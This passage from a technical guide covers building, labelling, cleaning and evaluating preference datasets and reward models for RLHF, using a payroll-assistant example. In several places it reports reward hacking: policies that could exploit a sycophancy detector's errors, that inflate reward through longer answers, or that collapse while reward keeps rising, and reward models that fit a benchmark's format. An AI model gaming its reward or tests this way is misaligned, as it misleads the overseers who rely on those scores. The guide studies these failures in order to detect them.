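| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
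| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that checked only that test and answer length would have considered the length penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged. The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident.

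Some corrections limit length without reducing chat quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that rescaling the reward raised Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average answer grew by only seven tokens. A team using this method would still need to check whether its model had become more confident or less accurate.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or removes too much. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out those failures. They recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses. These tests can only detect changes in features the team measures.

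Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so using it requires reliably detecting both false beliefs and agreement with them. The researchers have not tested the penalty in training and warn that a policy could exploit the detector's mistakes.

A crude penalty could also make the assistant ignore useful information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is closely related to the way models revise their answers when they receive new information, so reducing it may make them less responsive to context in general. The payroll assistant should recalculate if a manager says that the contract counts working days, but not if the manager insists that June has 31 days. The team needs pairs of both kinds, with the correct response chosen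 in each, so that the reward model can't succeed by always rewarding agreement or always rewarding correction.

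## Dividing the labelling between people and models

A language model can label a preference pair for a few cents, while a human label costs the payroll team about $5. But a model can repeat the same mistake on every pair it labels, so the team has to decide which of its 6,000 pairs a model can label and how people should check the results.

### How a model labels a pair

The team sends the model a prompt containing the guidelines, the customer's question and the two responses, and asks for a short reason followed by a choice of A or B. The prompts in *RLTHF* follow this pattern and leave room for a few labelled examples. If the task has a known answer, the team can add it to the prompt.

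Model judges can favour a response because of its position. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt that tells the model to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. A team can check whether such an instruction works by submitting each pair in both orders, as Huang and colleagues did in their legal benchmark. If the choice changes with the order, a person should decide.

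The same prompt can also produce different judgements on different calls, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) points out. Averaging several calls reduces this variation, but it can't remove a preference that appears in all of them.

Preference labelling by models dates from 2022, when Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model choose between responses using a written list of principles, and used its choices in place of human labels for harmlessness. In 2023 the UltraFeedback project extended AI feedback to general chat by having GPT-4 score responses from many models. Reinforcement learning with such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

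### What a label costs

Suppose a judging prompt is 2,500 tokens long and the reply 300 tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, one judgement costs 1.2 cents, and judging a pair in both orders costs 2.4 cents. Labelling all 6,000 payroll pairs this way would cost $144. One human label for each pair would take 500 hours and cost $30,000 at $60 an hour.

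The cost difference is smaller when the human work is cheap and the model's work is elaborate. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 paper on an open collection of preference pairs and reward models, estimates that each human-labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Its sample budget assumes $0.50 for a person's label, $0.05 for a model's label guided by human examples, and $0.01 per pair for filtering at scale. Some of its authors also labelled pairs without pay, so these figures may understate the cost of the human work.

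If a model's mistakes were random, a team would have little reason to pay people to label. Under the earlier formula for random mistakes, human labels that are right 85% of the time are worth only about 1.4 times as much as model labels that are right 80% of the time, but in the payroll example they cost about 200 times as much. The case for human labels therefore depends on the mistakes that a model makes consistently.

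### Where models judge well

Early tests found that strong models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). That is an average, and agreement differs between questions with a checkable answer and matters of taste. The Skywork developers split their human-verified pairs into these two groups, relabelled them in four ways, and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

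| Method of labelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Models alone came within six points of unaided people on objective pairs but were 13 points behind on subjective ones. The original labels came from annotators who could consult models, so the test probably favours methods that combine people and models.

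Models that reason at length are much better at judging answers to checkable questions. On JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest reasoning setting. A combination of all the judges used in the Skywork project scored 87.8%, and the project's best reward model scored 83.4%. The reward model was better than the combination at predicting chatbot users' votes, by 79.8% to 75.7%. Skywork's developers also found models more reliable than their own annotators on mathematics and code, because the annotators weren't experts in every topic.

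### Mistakes that a judge repeats

Model judges may favour answers they wrote themselves. Measuring this bias takes care, because a model that writes better answers should rank its own higher. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several methods of separating quality from bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, by about the same amount.

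Hiding the models' names did not reduce the judges' self-preference, and neither did removing the rubric. The bias was about 8% weaker when the judges could see the names, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Other studies find weaker self-preference or none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than the other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 points higher. A Qwen judge gave its own family a rate 2.8 points lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of self-preference among its judges.

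Self-preference matters most when the two responses come from different models, because it can then decide which response wins. A team can avoid this by using a judge unrelated to either model. When both responses come from the payroll assistant, the judge can't favour one model over another, although it might still prefer whichever response is more like its own writing.

A panel of judges from several families can cancel out some individual biases, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $n$ judges is worth about

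$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 32 judges are worth 3.1, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which correlated errors had this effect on panels of models.

A model with a high benchmark score doesn't always produce useful labels. When Melikidze and colleagues were choosing a judge for their active-learning system, a Skywork reward model beat a large Qwen model on RewardBench 2. But in early experiments, using the reward model's scores as labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, so they chose Qwen. A team should therefore train a small model on a sample of the labels before paying for the rest.

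### Forty million pairs with human guidance

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a detailed public example of people and models sharing the work. Its developers gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them with labels from language models, and kept 26 million. The process had six steps:

1. **Describe each pair.** Language models recorded the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. When people checked 500 of these descriptions, they agreed with the task type in 96% of cases and with the objectivity label in 87%.
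2. **Build a gold set.** Annotators labelled pairs using these descriptions, search engines and language models. They had to search the web when checking facts and have a model run the code when judging programs. They could not leave the decision to a model.
3. **Find the reward model's mistakes.** The developers trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs, known as the silver set, and tested it on the gold set. They then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about.
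4. **Label those pairs with models.** For each pair, the prompt included up to eight similar pairs from the gold set with their human labels. Several models judged the pair, each more than once, and the developers combined the results.
5. **Repeat.** Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.
6. **Filter the rest.** The developers trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept an existing label if it agreed with this gold reward model and with either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the language models. People did no labelling at this stage.

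The retrieval rule in the third step sets how many similar pairs to collect. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose, the number is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the reward model scores the correct payroll answer 1.2 and the wrong one 0.8. The difference of 0.4 gives $p = \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$, so the rule collects $\lceil 8 \times 0.40 \rceil = 4$ similar pairs. If the model had ranked the answers the wrong way round, the rule would collect eight. At $p = 0.95$ it would collect only one.

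Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The final collection therefore contains more than 200 pairs for every human label.

People who checked a sample of the filtered pairs agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its proposed reversals. If the 86% rate holds throughout, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million kept labels. Adding reversed pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

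### What the human labels added

The developers compared curated and uncurated data using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model they had started with. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.8% of the curated collection, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

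They also tested each part of the process separately, in a single round. Filtering the new pairs with models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the models' prompts improved it by 0.9 points over model labelling without them.

The gap grew over eight rounds. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the accumulated pairs.

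| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, with rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human labels were most useful when annotators had help. In a separate test, the same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs. Their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had the model-written descriptions, and by 3.2 under the full protocol with search engines and language models. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators started, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling might only reflect a difference between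 sets.

The comparison between people and models is already dated. The developers mostly used judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet near the end, and could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Newer judges would probably add more than 0.1 points. The legal and uncertainty tests below use models from 2026, but neither repeats the Skywork experiment, so the current gap is unknown.

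### Finding the pairs that need a person

A team can save most of its human labels for the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. The method in *RLTHF* looks for these in four steps:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the results.
2. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. A large gap in favour of the labelled winner suggests that the label is right, and a large gap in the other direction suggests that it is wrong.
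3. The method reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People then label the pairs next to these in the ranking.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on the model labels that look most reliable. The cycle then starts again.

For example, if the method trusts labels with a gap above 1.5 points, it reverses those with a gap below −1.5, and people start labelling at −1.5 and work upwards.

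On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the final reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies on them with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to the supervised model's.

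| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Final *RLTHF* reward model | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Reference labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers took both the human labels and the reference labels in these experiments from the altered datasets described earlier, in which they had reversed every label that a reward model contradicted. Some of the "human" labels were therefore the reward model's. The resulting labels were easy for a reward model to learn, which probably made the method look better than it would with new annotators.

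How the human labels were used also mattered. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% without the extra weight for human labels and the removal of doubtful model labels. With no human labels at all, it reached 75.7%, so the reward model could not correct GPT-4o mini's errors by retraining on its own selections.

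### Why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide

Another approach is to ask the judge how confident it is and send the least certain pairs to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites earlier work that reported savings of 50% to 96% with confidence-based routing. But Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found that a current model's stated confidence was almost useless for this purpose. In the test, GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice, predicted how often each side would come up, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The error in each prediction could range from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 2.

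| Information in the description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

In the dice test, the model was most confident when it had no information and had low confidence in almost perfect predictions. Dice are very different from payroll questions, but the model's confidence also did not track its errors on a set of ordinary sentence pairs.

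A judge's prediction can be uncertain because the judge has too little information about what experts would say, or because experts really do disagree. More labels help only in the first case, so choosing pairs by uncertainty alone can send experts the wrong ones, even when the uncertainty is measured accurately. Lail separates the two cases by treating the judge's prediction as a number of imaginary votes and adding real votes to them. On the sentence pairs, each prediction was worth about five votes. If the judge predicts that 80% of specialists would prefer payroll answer A, that counts as four votes for A and one for B. If two specialists then choose B, the estimate for A falls to four votes out of seven, or 57%.

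For the main test, Lail used 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, revealed up to ten labels for each pair, and then revealed more for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing those pairs by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing them by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so a team can start with that rule, without the statistical model.

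Human labels can also improve the judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using a fixed number of labels to correct the whole panel's scores usually works better than using them to select the most accurate judges.

Annotators should choose before they see the model's label. *Double Triangle Annotation* describes research in which people who saw a model's labels became more confident and tended to follow its suggestions, but did not work faster. The Skywork protocol could also bias annotators towards the model's judgement, since models checked many of the objective responses before annotators read them.

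### Law, finance and medicine

Older evidence from specialist fields was discouraging. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the same guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best single model without extended reasoning averaged about 69% across five tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.5% on one legal task and 47% on another. Reasoning models brought little improvement, but the models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and they classified texts rather than comparing answers.

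Newer models do much better on legal preferences. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better of two answers to Chinese legal questions 86.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 83.7% of the time. The best specially trained reward models scored about 78%. In a further test, all five models judged better when given a reference answer.

| Judge | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
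|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% |

The small Qwen model with a reference answer almost matched Claude Opus 4.7 without one. An expert who writes one good reference can therefore improve the labels on every pair that shares the prompt. References were less reliable for legal drafting, where they lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5. Asking judges to write their own rubrics did not consistently help.

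These scores are probably higher than a team would see on its own data. The benchmark includes only pairs with a clear difference in quality and an automatic label that a human annotator confirmed. Even so, annotators agreed with each other on only 79% of the pairs in a small blind recheck.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built another legal benchmark entirely from model labels. Four model judges labelled 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. The labels are therefore consistent, but the judges could still share mistakes about the law.

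The researchers made one difficult judgement much easier by removing the relevant passage from half of the source texts, so they knew in advance which questions had no answer there. For these questions, the judge only had to say whether a response attempted an answer or declined, and that determined the pair's label. The payroll team can do the same with its incomplete questions. Once a specialist has noted which fact is missing, a model can check whether each response asks for it.

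### Routing the payroll pairs

The payroll team can let a model label a pair when the reference sheet settles which response is better, and give the rest to people. The sheet usually covers the answers to four of the team's six types of request: pay calculations, deadlines, leave, and starters and leavers. These types account for 4,400 pairs, of which 20% omit a fact or contain a mistaken assumption.

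| Pairs | Number | Who labels them first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions of those four types | 3,520 | A model with the reference sheet, in both orders |
| Incomplete or mistaken questions of those four types | 880 | Trained annotators |
| Messages to employees | 600 | Office managers |
| Corrections of past mistakes | 1,000 | Payroll specialists |

A pair moves from the model to people if the model's choice changes with the order of the responses or the sheet doesn't cover the question. If that happens with 15% of the 3,520 pairs, people label another 528, which brings their total to 3,008. They also label a random 300 of the remaining 2,992 without seeing the model's choices. At three labels per pair and the earlier flat rate of $5 a label, the human work costs $49,620, compared with $90,000 if people labelled all 6,000 pairs. The model's labels cost about $84. Paying specialists more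 for the corrections would raise both human totals.

If people reject 30 of the 300 checked labels, the model's error rate is about 10%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The team should look for a pattern in those 30. If most of them favour answers that assume calendar days, for example, the team can correct the prompt and relabel all the affected pairs for a few dollars. If they are concentrated in one type of request, people should label that type again. The check covers only about 75 pairs of each type, so the team would need to check more before relying on a difference of a few percentage points between types.

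## Assembling, cleaning and testing the dataset

The payroll team now has 6,000 labelled pairs from a language model, trained annotators, office managers and payroll specialists. To turn them into one dataset, the team validates the records, removes duplicates, splits off test data, removes overlap with other tests, sets the mixture of tasks, and documents where each pair came from. The order matters because a duplicate that remains when the data is split can end up in both the training and test data, and the team can't set the mixture until it knows which pairs remain.

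### Validating the records

A program can check that every record has a prompt, two different responses, a permitted label and a guideline version, and that no response stops in the middle of a sentence. These checks can't detect a reversed label, because the record still passes all of them. To find reversed labels, the team has to compare them with other evidence, such as the annotators' written reasons. If the labels on control items are 15% correct in one file and 85% correct in every other file, someone has probably swapped two columns.

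Such a comparison exposed a scoring error in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had rated each response in that dataset for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had also written a critique with an overall score. The developers of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, used the overall score to pick the chosen responses. Argilla, a company that makes annotation tools, sorted the chosen responses by score and read the ones at the top. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, many were bad and had highly negative critiques but very high scores, in most cases the maximum of 10.

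Argilla then replaced the overall score with the average of the four ratings. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the chosen response in about 30,000 of 63,000 examples. Most of these changes probably came from the new scoring rule rather than from correcting faulty scores, because Argilla had narrowed those down to about 2,000 examples.

The problem barely showed in benchmark scores, so someone had to read the records to find it. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, from the same starting point as Zephyr and with nearly the same recipe. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with 90.6% and 7.34 for Zephyr.

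Reducing four ratings to one label also discards information. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, UltraFeedback's single label has to favour one of them. A team that keeps the original ratings can later change how it combines them without paying for new labels.

### Duplicates and the split

Exact duplicates are easy to find once a program has removed differences in spacing and capital letters. The payroll team can also replace names, dates and amounts with placeholders to find near-duplicates, such as two managers' questions that differ only in whether the employee starts on 9 or 11 June. Someone should read a sample of the matches before the program deletes anything, because a short phrase such as "paid by working days" can change the correct answer. If two copies of a pair have opposite labels, the team should keep one copy and treat the labels as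 two judgements of it.

The train-test split must keep all pairs from one prompt or conversation together. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs. If a team put a random 10% of pairs in the test set, the chance that a test pair had none of the other five pairs from its ranking in the training set would be $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, so nearly every test prompt would also appear in training. Conversations have the same problem, since each later turn contains the earlier ones. The payroll team also keeps all of a firm's questions on one side of the split, because a firm tends to ask about the same pay arrangements in the same words.

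The team uses 4,500 pairs for training, 500 for tuning choices such as the mixture of tasks, and 1,000 for the final test. It doesn't use the test pairs until the end. If it used them to pick the best of ten equally good versions, the winner could look up to two points better than it is.

### Overlap with other tests

In 2024 the Skywork developers released 80,000 preference pairs, and reward models trained on them reached the top of RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert then searched for RewardBench prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a Skywork prompt. He found 673 matches, equal to more than a fifth of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts. About 530 were in mathematics and coding. Some matches may be stock phrases rather than copied questions, but others were long and plainly identical.

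The overlap seems to have been accidental. It came from a part of the dataset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had written from an empty chat template. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts. Model-written prompts therefore need the same check as collected ones. Skywork released a second version without the matching pairs. With this version, the 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.3 on RewardBench 2, only slightly below the 75.8 it scored with the first.

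Preference data can also overlap with the tests used to evaluate the policy. UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Argilla learned this only after training Notus, and had to warn readers not to trust the model's TruthfulQA score.

Matching words misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, the first author of the HelpSteer papers, looked for a subtler sign of overlap. Some JudgeBench questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Removing the instruction and the repeated letters shouldn't affect which response is correct, but it lowered the accuracy of four Skywork reward models by 4.6 to 5.9 points. The one trained on the most data fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, which suggests that it had learned the format of the test.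 Wang doesn't consider this proof, and the 13.6-point drop amounts to only 21 of 154 answers.

The payroll team can search for matching words first, then use a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find the closest remaining matches. Someone should read these matches before deciding which to remove.

### Setting the mixture

Different sources improve different skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's pairs, on the pairs used for Tülu 3, and on both. The Skywork pairs helped most with safety and with recognising off-topic answers, while the Tülu pairs helped most with factual accuracy. Using both gave the best average for every base model they tried. But adding sources doesn't always help, as the results for HelpSteer3's subsets showed. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter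 Qwen model beat some models ten times their size, so a team whose reward model is weak in mathematics may need a different base model instead of more pairs.

A source of preference data should resemble the intended use and contain clear contrasts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models that were each trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. SHP's comparisons had the strongest connection to the test data by the paper's measure, but UltraFeedback's own pairs gave higher accuracy because they produced much larger score differences.

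If the payroll team added its 4,500 training pairs to all 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, payroll pairs would make up 10% of the total, and the reward model would mostly learn the public annotators' standard. If the team instead drew 4,500 public pairs at random, payroll pairs would make up half of the mixture. The team can compare both versions on its tuning pairs, but with only 500 of them, it should act only on large differences.

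### Source, licence and version

Problems often come to light after training, so every record needs enough detail for the team to find and remove the affected pairs.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Help-desk log, 2026, firm 212 |
| Responses | Payroll assistant, version 3 |
| Label | A much better; annotators 07, 11 and 16; guidelines version 2 |
| Terms | Customer agreement allows training; copy dated March 2026 |
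| Split | Training |
| Dataset version | 1.2; label corrected after a recheck |

A dataset's licence covers only the rights that its publisher can grant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* lists the dataset's licence as MIT, which allows almost any use. But the dataset's ratings came from GPT-4, and providers of commercial models commonly forbid customers from using outputs to develop a competing model. An MIT licence can't cancel terms that the dataset's creators accepted when they used GPT-4. A lawyer would need to judge whether those terms also bind someone who only downloads the data.

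The restrictions can apply to labels as well as responses, since a model's choice of A or B is also an output. The payroll team has nearly 3,000 labels from a model. A payroll assistant might not compete with a general chatbot, but the team should read the provider's terms and keep a dated copy. It could also use an open model whose licence permits training on its outputs. HelpSteer2's labels come from people, and its CC-BY-4.0 licence allows commercial use with attribution.

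The team should give each release a new version number and never overwrite an earlier release. After Lambert found the RewardBench overlap, the leaderboard could flag affected models only if their developers had disclosed which dataset they used.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Once the dataset is clean, the team trains a reward model on it and checks how often the model ranks the 1,000 held-out pairs as the annotators did. If it gets 70% right, the standard error is

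$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 67% to 73%.

Errors in the held-out labels also lower a reward model's measured accuracy. If the model is right on a share $a$ of pairs, the labels are right on a share $q$, and their errors are independent, the two agree on a share $aq + (1-a)(1-q)$ of pairs. If 84% of the labels are correct, a measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of about 79%.

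To test whether held-out accuracy reveals bad training labels, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels reversed, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, 30% by 4.5, and 50% by 17.4, at which point the model was guessing.

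The payroll team would not notice a drop of 0.9 points on 1,000 pairs, and it has no clean model to compare with. Testing a clean model on the same pairs would help a little, since the two models would disagree on only about 11% of them. But the standard error of the difference would still be about 1.1 points, and the team would need roughly 5,600 pairs for a drop of 0.9 points to reach two standard errors.

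### Score margins

In Wu's experiment, the average margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) was much more sensitive to reversed labels. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the small model and about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. As the earlier formula for random slips predicts, the scores moved closer together but mostly kept their order.

A margin is hard to interpret by itself because it also depends on the size of the reward model and the training settings. The payroll team can train a separate reward model on each collection round, using the same settings and number of pairs, and compare the margins on the same held-out pairs. An unusually low margin is a reason to recheck a sample of that round's labels. The labeling may have been careless, or the pairs may be closer in quality because the assistant has improved.

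It also mattered which pairs had errors. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the resulting model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean data. Reversing a random 30% changed the ranking of only 20% of test pairs. Gao and colleagues had found no significant difference when errors fell mainly on close calls. Wu's test was harsher because it reversed all of the closest pairs, which left the model no correctly labeled examples among them. A shared misunderstanding about close cases is therefore more worrying than scattered mistakes.

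### Why high RewardBench scores promised too little

Public benchmarks can show whether the new data have damaged general abilities, such as recognising unsafe answers, but they are less useful for choosing a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests did not consistently improve. One 20-billion-parameter model scored 90.2 on RewardBench and averaged 63.3 on six newer tests, while GPT-4o scored 86.7 and averaged 67.7.

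RewardBench no longer separated strong models well, partly because the best already scored about 95. Of its top 20 models, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Developers may also have tuned their models to the test. Malik and colleagues had not tuned their own models for RewardBench or RewardBench 2, and they found that scores on the two benchmarks were more closely related for those models than for other developers' models.

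The link to policy training was weaker still. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the top models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with RLHF results. In the Nemotron-Cascade project, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. With their 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

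RewardBench 2 fixes several of these problems. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and its developers checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A new category contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It rewards models for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

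Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tests when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. They could identify poor reward models but not rank the better ones, and a high score didn't make up for the mismatch, described earlier, between a reward model and the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of using the published reward model.

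Later tests check for problems that accuracy doesn't reveal. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a judgement before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

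RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. This happened in 36.7% of its correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Training on labels alone can make the problem worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also the share of correct choices with faulty reasons, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded correct reasons as well as correct choices, accuracy reached 76.3%, the share with faulty reasons fell to 29.2%, and the resulting policies improved.

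The comparison of two judges can't establish that faulty reasons caused the collapse, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which could also have helped. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and marked the models' reasons against them, so the measure may favour models that reason like Gemini.

Some newer benchmarks directly report how their scores relate to policy results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models was closer to their ranking by reinforcement learning results than the rankings from two alternatives were. The rank correlation was only 0.37, though, and the figures are consistent with a ranking of just six models.

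### Best-of-N and a small policy run

Best-of-N sampling takes little compute and tests whether a reward model can pick better responses from the current policy. The result depends on which model or person judges the selected responses. Wu sampled 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had reward models trained on corrupted labels pick the best, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the best-of-64 picks scored no better than random picks, but the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more responses.

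The highest of 64 scores will nearly always exceed the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless. The corrupted model's scores were not quite random, because they had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Reversing half the labels removes all the information in them, so the lack of any gain was expected. A rise in a reward model's own scores is therefore not evidence of better responses. Wu used another reward model as the judge, but a team deciding whether to accept a dataset should use human judges.

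A short training run is the test closest to the real use. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a design that a small team could copy. It trains one policy for 100 steps with each of four reward models, keeping the prompts, starting policy, settings and number of generated responses the same. The reward models stay fixed during training, and the final evaluation uses judges unrelated to them, so any consistent difference between the resulting policies should come from the reward models. The payroll team needs two such runs, one with its existing reward model and one with the new one. It should save several versions of the policy during each run, because the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse while its reward was still rising.

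Annotators who labelled none of the training pairs then compare the policies' responses to new prompts without knowing which policy wrote which response, because annotators from the original group might share the habits that the reward model learned from them. Payroll specialists separately count wrong amounts, which the annotators may miss.

The team sets its pass marks before seeing any results.

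| Test | Payroll version | Accept the dataset if |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 1,000 pairs, also reported by type of request | The new reward model beats the existing one overall and no type is clearly worse |
| Score margin | One reward model for each collection round | A recheck explains any unusually low margin |
| Public benchmarks | RewardBench 2 and two others | No score falls sharply |
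| Best of 16 | 300 new prompts, selected response against a random one | People prefer the selected response at least 56% of the time |
| Policy run | 300 new prompts, new policy against existing policy | People prefer the new policy at least 56% of the time and wrong amounts do not increase |

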